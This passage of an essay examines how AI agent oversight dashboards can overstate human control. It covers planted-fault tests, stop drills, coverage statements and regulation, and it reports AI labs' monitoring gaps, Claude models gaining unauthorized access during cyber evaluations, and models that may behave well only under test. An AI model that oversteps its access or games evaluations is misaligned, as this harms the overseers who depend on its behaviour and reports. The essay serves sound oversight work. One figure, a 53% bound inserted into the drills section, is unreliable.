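None of these studies varied the claims on a monitoring screen about its coverage or its power to stop a system while leaving the system unchanged. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Two groups would supervise the same refund agents with the same faults, one under the heading "All agents monitored" and the other under "12 of at least 14 agents monitored". The researchers would record how often people reported faulty and sound refunds, to see whether the heading changed their sensitivity or their criterion. They would also record whether anyone looked for the missing agents, which neither d′ nor c would capture. A second version could change only the description of the stop button.

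If the reassuring heading cut the hit rate from 80% to 60%, and each person faced one faulty refund, the experiment would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the heading cut the rate only to 75%, the experiment would need about 1,100 per group. Planning for the smaller effect would be prudent, because the effect of fake sliders shrank from one point to about a tenth of a point.

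## Testing whether oversight works as displayed

The refund company can test each claim on its dashboard against evidence from another source, without waiting for that experiment, to find out whether the dashboard overstates control. Zhu and Cai apply this standard to agents in general, and call success verifiable only if someone can check it without relying on the model's account. They also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

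### Matching records one by one

Reconciliation tests a coverage claim by matching two records of the same activity, entry by entry. Comparing totals is quicker but can miss errors that cancel out. If the dashboard and the payment processor both show 1,000 refunds for the day, matching them by transaction number might still reveal 30 refunds that never reached the dashboard and another 30 that it counted twice. The company should also look for refunds that appear only on the dashboard, since an agent may have requested them without the processor paying. Sorting the missing entries by agent, customer and hour shows whether they cluster, as J.P. Morgan's missing orders did around three clients.

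The outside record has to be complete, and assembling it can expose a gap. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

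Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about the scope of the problem, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of the search. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so an incident of another kind might be harder to find.

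### Comparing the screen with the system

A company can test a visibility claim by picking random moments, recording what the dashboard shows for an agent, and checking the agent's actual condition another way, such as by looking at its latest payments in the ledger. Suppose the company does this 500 times. In 490 checks the dashboard shows green and the agent is working properly, in eight it shows red and the agent is faulty, and in two it shows green and the agent is faulty. The dashboard is right in 99.6% of the checks but shows green for two of the ten faults.

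Ten faults are too few to reveal much about how the dashboard handles them, and a reliable system will produce even fewer, so a company that wants to find out has to introduce faults deliberately.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have done this for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software shows that the threat was fictional. It also alerts screeners when they miss one, and records their results. The United States switched its programme off after the attacks of September 2001, for fear of delays and panic, and began bringing it back in October 2003. According to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the new version had about 2,400 images, up from about 200.

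The planted images may also make screeners better at finding real threats. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. Earlier experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that rarity mainly made people less willing to report a target. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped reduce this reluctance when targets became rare again.

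Planting faults to test an operator can overstate how well the operator usually performs, because it makes faults more common. If one refund in 500 is really faulty, and the company plants enough duplicate refunds in one test week to make it one in 50, the operator will probably do better that week than in the other 51. Planting faults at a steady rate all year avoids this, because the operator then always works under test conditions.

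A projected image also tests only whether a screener can read an X-ray. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case an alarm went off, but the officer who searched the investigator by hand missed a fake bomb taped to their back. Screeners' scores on projected images would not have revealed that failure. The investigators were trying to beat the checkpoint, so their success rate isn't an estimate of how often ordinary smugglers succeed.

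### Planting a bad refund

The refund company could submit a duplicate claim through the same channel as real customers, payable to its own bank account so that it can recover the money. It would then check whether the log recorded the payment, whether the dashboard displayed it, and whether the operator reported it and stopped the agent. Suppose the company plants 60 such claims, 57 appear on the dashboard, and the operator reports 30. Of the 30 unreported claims, 27 were displayed, so repairing the data feed would do little good.

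Participants in a seminar, in discussions edited by Langer and colleagues, suggested measuring a system's performance with and without oversight. The comparison matters because an automatic limit may block some planted faults whatever the operator does. If the company loses as much money with the operator at the screen as without, the oversight isn't effective.

Operators may learn to recognize the tests. Airport screeners can memorize a small library of test images, and a refund operator will soon notice if every planted claim comes from a customer with no purchase history. The best source of realistic tests is probably the company's own past faults, with the names and amounts changed. The company can also compare how operators handle planted faults with how they handled real ones that it discovers later. If an operator caught 95% of the planted duplicates but only 60% of the real ones that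 turn up in the quarterly accounts, the tests are too easy or too obvious.

### Timing a stop from the fault

A stop drill should start the clock when the fault begins and end it at the last action in a record outside the dashboard. A drill at the refund company might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent starts paying duplicates |
| 10:01:00 | Duplicates appear on the dashboard |
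| 10:04:00 | Operator presses "Stop" |
| 10:04:02 | Dashboard shows "stopped" |
| 10:05:30 | Last duplicate in the processor's ledger |

In the drill, the system took five and a half minutes to stop, though a vendor could truthfully advertise a two-second stop. At 20 refunds a minute, that delay allows 110 refunds, about 29 of them after the screen said "stopped".

After a stop drill, the company should keep watching the ledger for a while in case a queue or a helper agent resumes the work. It should also run some drills at night and without warning, since a team that expects a drill will have someone watching the screen. Drills on a copy of the system are safer, but the copy may lack the forgotten server or extra key that would let the real agents keep running. If the agents can move a lot of money, stopping the live ones a few times a year is worth annoying some customers.

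### What sixty clean drills prove

One successful demonstration shows only that a stop can work. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of n independent drills without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, and for more than about 30 drills the answer is close to

3 / n

If none of 60 drills fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. If one fails, the bound rises to nearly 8%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 drills without a failure. Anthropic's wider search recovered only four incidents, so the exact bound on the miss rate is 53%.

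Drills support a conclusion about oversight only if they are independent and representative. Pressing the same button 60 times in one afternoon is closer to one drill than to 60, and drills by the most experienced operator don't measure how well the weekend replacement would do. A company that holds one drill a week needs more than a year to complete 60, and it will probably have changed the software by then.

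The same arithmetic applies to stopping times. If 60 representative drills all finish within six minutes, the company can be about 95% confident that at least 95% of stops would take six minutes or less. The average time is less useful, because one slow stop can do more harm than all the others together.

### Faults that wait for an emergency

A broken stop button causes no trouble until someone needs it, so one that fails in March may go unnoticed until an emergency in November while the dashboard still shows it as available. Regular tests limit how long a failure can stay hidden.

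If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and the company tests the function at intervals of T, the chance of a failure in any one interval is about λT. A failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so it lasts for half the interval on average. The share of time for which the function is unavailable is therefore about

λT / 2

If a stop button fails 0.1 times a year on average, and each failure goes unnoticed until the next test, yearly testing leaves the button broken 5% of the time (0.1 × 1 / 2), or about 18 days a year. Quarterly testing reduces this to 1.25%, or about four and a half days.

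The formula assumes that each test finds every failure and that someone repairs the fault at once. Suppose the quarterly test only confirms that the button sends its command, and so finds 80% of failures. The other 20%, or 0.02 failures a year, go undetected until a full test. If the company does a full test only every five years, average unavailability is about 1% from the failures the quarterly test finds and 5% from the rest. The total of 6% is higher than it would be with a single full test each year.

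The assumption of a constant failure rate fits corroding valves better than software, which tends to break when somebody changes it. Knight Capital's router, for example, became dangerous when staff installed new code. The refund company should therefore test its stop button after every change to the agents, their tools or their permissions, and use scheduled tests only as a backup.

### Diagnostic coverage

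Safety engineers also build equipment that tests itself, and they rate the self-tests by diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures detected / rate of all dangerous failures

To calculate diagnostic coverage, engineers list every way each component can fail, estimate how often each failure occurs, and decide which failures are dangerous and which the self-tests would detect. Suppose a shutdown relay has three dangerous failures, with rates of 60, 30 and 10 per billion hours, and the self-tests detect the two most common. Diagnostic coverage is then 90/100, or 90%. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery controls, counts 90% as medium and 99% as high.

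The coverage figure is accurate only if the list of dangerous failures is complete. If the relay has a fourth dangerous failure that nobody thought of, with a rate of 50 and no test to detect it, true coverage is 90/150, or 60%. This is unlikely for a relay, because engineers have decades of experience with how relays break. Nobody can write a complete list for an AI agent. The agent that decided damaged LED boards belonged in a fridge failed in a way that no reasonable list would have included, and its next failure may be just as odd. Its failures also have no stable rates, because a new model, tool or instruction can suddenly change them.

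A vendor who claims that a monitor "detects 95% of dangerous behaviour" can only have measured the share the monitor detected in a particular set of tests. The claim "detected 95 of 100 planted faults of these six types" would be honest and more useful. Diagnostic coverage still works well for the ordinary equipment around an agent, such as the log server, the network connection and the switch that cuts off the agent's credentials.

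### What AI companies report about their own monitoring

The companies that build the most capable agents also run many of them internally, and they have begun to publish how they monitor them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every use of models with tools. The company now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. It extended this to all use of its Astra model with tools after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

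OpenAI also published response-time targets that a stop drill could test. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A team that just met both targets would decide to pause an hour after the activity was detected. In that hour, an agent taking 20 actions a minute would have taken 1,200. The hour excludes the time before detection and the time the pause takes to work. Publishing the targets is still better than saying "we can intervene quickly", because outsiders can work out how much delay they allow.

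OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the system in more detail. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Detectors first examine a model's internal activity, and cases can then go to an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. If each of the four automated layers passes on 95% of the real problems it receives, and each later layer receives only what the previous one passes on, 81% of real problems will reach people. A good result for one layer therefore can't replace a test that runs from the detectors all the way to a person.

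OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and attempts to defeat it. Combining these methods is sensible because each has a different weakness. For example, recorded incidents include only those that somebody caught, so a monitor may do well on them and still miss the kind that nobody has caught yet.

An outside test in the summer of 2026 found that some activity by OpenAI's agents had gone unmonitored (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not evaluated that claim (Constantin, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, 2026). Repeating the test would be a better check on the patches than further statements from either side.

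Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models is low. It separates monitoring that reviews activity afterwards from measures that block an action, which many product dashboards blur together. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test would undermine planted-fault tests more than an inattentive operator could. The report also discloses an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted, which thezvi comments on in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

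In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

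This outside review comes close to suggesting that Anthropic does not have its agents under control. A weak agent can be safe even when monitoring is poor, but the agreement about risk will not last as the models improve unless the monitoring improves too.

Jurkovic and colleagues also described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the company's argument but could not test its monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it asked for no redactions. Its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

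Reviewers' access has since improved. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This review concerned the automation of AI research, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence about monitoring.

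monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test six claims about monitoring separately. One claim is that monitors cover every internal use of agents, another that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and a third that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Separate verdicts would prevent a good result on detection from hiding a poor one on coverage. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking, so a company that passed all six tests would have shown that it would notice a rogue agent, but would still need stop drills to show that it could halt one.

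## Rules and standards for saying what oversight covers

After those tests, the refund company would know that its dashboard covers 40% of refunds and that its operator reports half of the planted duplicates. No law yet requires most companies that run AI agents to disclose such figures to anyone. The rules or standards for nuclear plants, chemical plants and trading firms each call for only part of this information.

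### Showing what is switched off

The closest thing to a binding rule on coverage is a US nuclear power regulation adopted after Three Mile Island. It requires direct indication of relief-valve position and automatic indication of whether safety systems are bypassed or operable. A bypassed system is one that staff have deliberately put out of action, usually to test or repair it. NRC's *Task I.D* explains that a good display of bypassed and operable systems could help prevent errors such as leaving a valve in the wrong position.

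The indication has to be automatic because people forget what they have switched off, as the grid coordinator's analyst did on the day of the 2003 blackout. The equivalent on a dashboard for AI agents would be a coverage figure that drops automatically when someone turns off an agent's log. Even in nuclear power, the requirement applies only to certain applicants for new plants and designs. For plants that had not already committed to such a display, the NRC's action plan recommended only a study of whether they needed one.

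Most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) advice on screens isn't binding. Its staff judge control rooms against the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, 2020), which cover the quality of displayed data, how often displays update, how software filters and suppresses alarms, and what happens to displays and controls when the equipment behind them degrades. But each criterion "is not a requirement", and a reviewer may accept a design that departs from it. Earlier NRC guidance recommends making disabled controls look different from active ones, for example by dimming their labels. Dashboards for AI agents should surely do the same for a pause button that is disconnected from its agent.

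Chemical plants and refineries rely on voluntary standards. ISA-101, from the International Society of Automation, covers operators' screens. It calls for a written design philosophy and a style guide but leaves much of the detail to the company. ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, cover alarms. They are more useful here because they call for lists of silenced alarms, which show operators which ones an operator has shelved for a limited time, which ones software is suppressing by design, and which ones staff have taken out of service.

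An agent dashboard that followed this practice would show "0 alerts, 14 suppressed" instead of "0 alerts". Citigroup's monitoring software would have had to show it was filtering out most alerts about suspended orders. The alarm standards also put the usual threshold for an alarm flood at ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. The operators at Milford Haven faced alarms at about 25 times that rate.

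Voluntary standards can have legal force. US plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals must document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice, usually by citing published standards. A plant manager who ignores ISA-18.2 may therefore have to explain why to a safety inspector, while the refund company has no such inspector.

### Limits, alerts and a signature

Trading firms face stricter rules. The US Market Access Rule, which took effect in 2011, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify once a year that the controls comply.

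Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 45 minutes, had certified that it had "processes" in place to comply with SEC Rule 15c3-5, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. The SEC treated this certification as a separate violation, because "certifying to the existence of processes is not equivalent" to certifying that the controls themselves comply.

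The certificate may have been literally true. Knight had a risk screen, a position limit and a system that emailed warnings, but none of them stopped an order. Similarly, a vendor's statement that "Agent 7 is subject to continuous monitoring" would remain true even if the monitoring never caught anything.

Outsiders would have learned little even from a correct certificate. The executive certifies that the controls are reasonably designed and meet the rule, not how often they work, and the broker keeps the certificate in its own records. The certificate is useful mainly because an executive with the power to spend money has to ask whether the controls work before signing it.

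The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are more specific about monitoring. While a firm is sending orders, it must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function must do this monitoring. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client responsible for each order, and it must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

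Because the regulation specifies that the kill function cancels "unexecuted" orders, a reader can tell that it does not undo completed trades. At Knight, such a function could have cancelled orders still waiting on the exchanges, but not the trades the firm had already made. A button marked "Stop all agents" gives no similar indication of what it leaves unaffected.

Regulators can set a limit as precise as five seconds for trading firms because the firms do similar work through exchanges that record every order. The same limit would be far too slow for an AI agent that can delete a database in one second, and pointless for one that takes a week to draft a report. A general rule for AI agents would probably have to require companies to state their own time limits and test them.

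### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a general rule, but its oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, or as a safety component in certain products. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the refund agents probably would not be, regardless of how much money they handled.

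Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to supply complete, correct and clear instructions. These must include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies, resist over-relying on it, override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

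Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In June 2026, Agent 365 kept activity data for 30 days, which would fall well short of that minimum.

These duties would rule out some overstated claims. Instructions for a high-risk system that described a stop button without mentioning that it leaves helper agents running would hardly be correct and clear. But Article 14 concerns the limitations of the AI system, and many of the gaps described in earlier sections were limitations of the monitoring. For example, no provider's instructions cover an agent that an employee never registered. A company that sells only the dashboard might fall outside these duties, because it provides neither the agent nor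 the service that uses it.

The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that deadline, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs later change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. What counts as a significant change will matter a great deal for agents, because vendors update them frequently.

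The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the European Commission formally recognises such a standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the matching parts of the Act. Until then, companies have no agreed test of whether people can oversee a system "effectively".

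ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary international document published in 2024, sets out a framework for the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how to observe a system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, what that transfer requires, and how to verify that it works. It is useful to cover those requirements, because a takeover that needs ten minutes of preparation does not give a person the same control as one that needs two seconds.

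### Regulating the screen itself

Another approach is to regulate what users see. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments already do this when they require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. The paper examines 22 agent systems and identifies six features that a regulator could require. These include a visible trace of the agent's actions, controls for interrupting the agent or taking over, and a display of the sandbox, the isolated environment that is supposed to contain the agent.

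Feng and colleagues' most useful proposal is that the screen should also report the sandbox's health, such as its age and any sign that activity has leaked out. Many products show that a sandbox exists, but few show whether it is working. Feng and colleagues would regulate this reporting first because vendors have the least reason to offer it voluntarily. The same reasoning applies to a list of what a dashboard leaves out, because a product with such a list looks worse than a competitor's without one.

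Requiring a feature could also lead to more dashboards that overstate human control. A vendor can satisfy a rule that demands a stop button by adding one, whether or not it works. Feng and colleagues warn that poor measures of sandbox health could deceive users, and they want evaluators to check that each required feature behaves as expected. Without that check, regulating interfaces would mostly produce certificates like Knight's.

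The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a case in which human control was mostly nominal. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A rule about screens would not have revealed the managers' interference. The EDPS offers practical advice on such problems and states that it is not interpreting the law.

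### The Autopilot case

General laws against misleading claims can apply to claims that overstate control, even without a rule specific to AI. The best-developed example concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, ruled that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) adds that Tesla's website had described trips that needed no action from the person in the driver's seat.

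The DMV adopted the findings of an administrative law judge. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the judge placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". A heading such as "All agents under control" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that every agent is behaving or only that each one has a pause button.

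Tesla replied that no customer had complained, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). This is weak evidence that nobody was misled, because someone who still believes a misleading claim has no reason to complain about it. Tesla also argued that its manuals and marketing repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car. In 2024, a judge had refused to dismiss the case on that ground, accepting the state's argument that a misleading name could attract customers unlawfully even with disclaimers, according to California Insider's *California Allows Tesla to Continue Sales in State for Now*. The same argument could apply to vendors who promise complete visibility in a headline and explain the exceptions further down.

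The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days either to stop using the name "Autopilot" or to confirm that its cars could operate without active human monitoring. Those are sensible options for any overstated claim. Tesla stopped using the name, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that there would be no suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

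This ended the threat to Tesla's licences but not the legal dispute. Four days earlier, Tesla had filed a complaint against the ruling, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla argued the DMV had not shown that consumers were actually confused. No court appears to have ruled on the suit yet.

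Buyers have found it harder to act together. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that let thousands of California owners sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. They did not decide whether the claims were false, and the case continues. It might be easier to prove what a dashboard's users saw, because every operator who logs in sees the same heading.

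In October 2026 Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe to help win approval for the software, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The new, clearer name is "Tesla Assisted Driving", as The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* reports. A regulator that must approve a product before sale can ask for an accurate name without first proving in court that the old one misled anyone.

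### False claims about detection and human involvement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could detect. It requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2024 it charged Evolv, a maker of AI security scanners, with falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons. One school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its software for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In an independent test, the software was 53% accurate on general text. Both companies settled.

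A vendor who claims that a monitor "catches 95% of dangerous actions" must meet the same requirement for evidence, at least if its customers count as consumers. Large companies that buy software usually have to rely on their contracts instead.

Securities law covers statements to investors. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto, which sold AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had told investors that the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people had to step in on most orders. Presto hid human involvement and a misleading dashboard exaggerates it, but either could matter to an investor.

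The main US rule against securities fraud also distinguishes silence from half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't break the rule's ban on misleading statements by saying nothing, but can break it by leaving out a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. If the refund company told investors that it monitored all its registered agents, knowing that two unregistered ones paid most of the refunds, it could be breaking the rule, though it probably wouldn't be if it had never mentioned monitoring.

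None of these cases concerned a dashboard for supervising agents. They also would not cover a misleading dashboard that a company builds for itself, because the person it misleads is the company's own employee, not a customer or an investor.

### A coverage statement for the refund company

No existing rule produces a full account of what oversight covers, but several produce parts of one. The table gives an example of a full account for the refund company, with the nearest rule beside each item. None of these rules binds the company.

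| Item | The company's statement | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Twelve registered agents, which paid 400 of yesterday's 1,000 refunds | Binding on EU trading firms, which must monitor all their algorithmic trading |
| Excluded | Two unregistered agents, which paid the other 600; emails from staff accounts; any agent nobody has found | Binding on some US nuclear applicants for bypassed safety systems; voluntary for suppressed alarms |
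| Age of data | Refund counts up to 60 seconds old and agent status up to 30 seconds old, then "unknown" | Binding on EU trading firms, whose alerts must appear within five seconds |
| Tested detection | Operator reported 30 of 60 duplicates planted among the twelve agents; no tests for wrong amounts or leaked data | AI Act will require accuracy figures for high-risk systems, but not for their overseers |
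| Who is watching | One operator, weekdays 9 to 5, who also answers approval requests; nobody at other times | Binding on EU trading firms during trading; AI Act will require competent overseers for high-risk systems |
| What a stop halts | The twelve agents, with the last refund 90 seconds after the button press in the latest drill | Binding on EU trading firms; AI Act will require a stop for high-risk systems |
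| What a stop misses | The two unregistered agents | None |
| What nobody can undo | Sent emails, and refunds already paid unless the customer returns them | None |
| Changes since testing | New payment tool added on 3 November; stop not tested since | None |

The figures become more informative when someone multiplies them. The dashboard covers 40% of refunds, the operator reports 50% of the duplicates on it, and somebody is watching for 40 of the week's 168 hours. If duplicates are spread evenly across refunds and hours, the operator will report

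0.40 × 0.50 × 40/168 ≈ 4.8%

of them while they are happening. Each of the three figures looks like an ordinary shortcoming, but together they mean that about 19 duplicates in 20 get past the operator. The company should print this result at the top. With only 60 planted duplicates, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%, so the overall figure could be between 3.5% and 6%.

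The company can also use the calculation to decide what to fix. Registering the two missing agents would raise the overall figure to about 12%, and monitoring around the clock would raise it to 20% if the night operator did as well as the day operator. Registration is far cheaper, so the company should do it first.

The line on stopping needs similar care. If the company has run twelve representative drills without a failure, "Twelve drills, no failures" is a better entry than "tested and reliable". By the same bound that applied to 60 drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

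### Attackers, readers and blame

Publishing the gaps in oversight can help attackers, since a thief who reads that nobody watches at weekends will know when to strike. The company should therefore not publish its staffing hours or the exact amount that triggers an alert. The operator, the auditor and the insurer can still see the full statement, while the public sees a summary that marks any omissions. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can submit small false claims at different hours and learn which ones succeed. An operator who trusts the dashboard has no reason to run such tests, and so is less likely to discover the gaps.

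AI agents could also read a coverage statement. An agent that hid bad behaviour, the risk Mitchell and colleagues raised, could learn from it exactly what nobody checks. The company should keep the full version out of any files its agents can open.

Another objection is that hardly anyone will read the statement. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) found that only one or two in every 1,000 online software shoppers opened the licence agreement. An operator with 200 approval requests to answer won't study a nine-line table either. The company could put the most important part where the operator already looks, by changing "0 alerts" to "0 alerts from 40% of refunds", and keep the full table for people who buy, audit or repair the system.

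A statement can also be useful before anyone reads it, because the company has to count its refunds and test its stop button to fill it in. The company could fill in the table without doing this work, so an outsider should check a few entries against the ledger. The on-screen wording also needs testing. Feng and colleagues recommend testing new interface rules on users in case they backfire, as the truthful formula did in the apartment-price experiments.

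The most serious objection is that disclosure can shift blame onto the operator. A company could hand over the table, get a signature and later argue that the operator knew about the gaps. The EDPS warns against using a human overseer to deflect accountability in this way, and one of its examples is a 2018 crash in Arizona. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators also faulted Uber for not doing enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

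A written statement can also protect an operator, because a record that the stop button never reached two of the agents is good evidence that the operator couldn't have stopped them. The executive who controls the budget should sign the statement, as the Market Access Rule requires of a broker's chief executive. An operator can't register another department's agents or hire a night shift, so the operator's signature would document a problem without giving anyone a reason to solve it. The statement should also say who will close each gap and by when.
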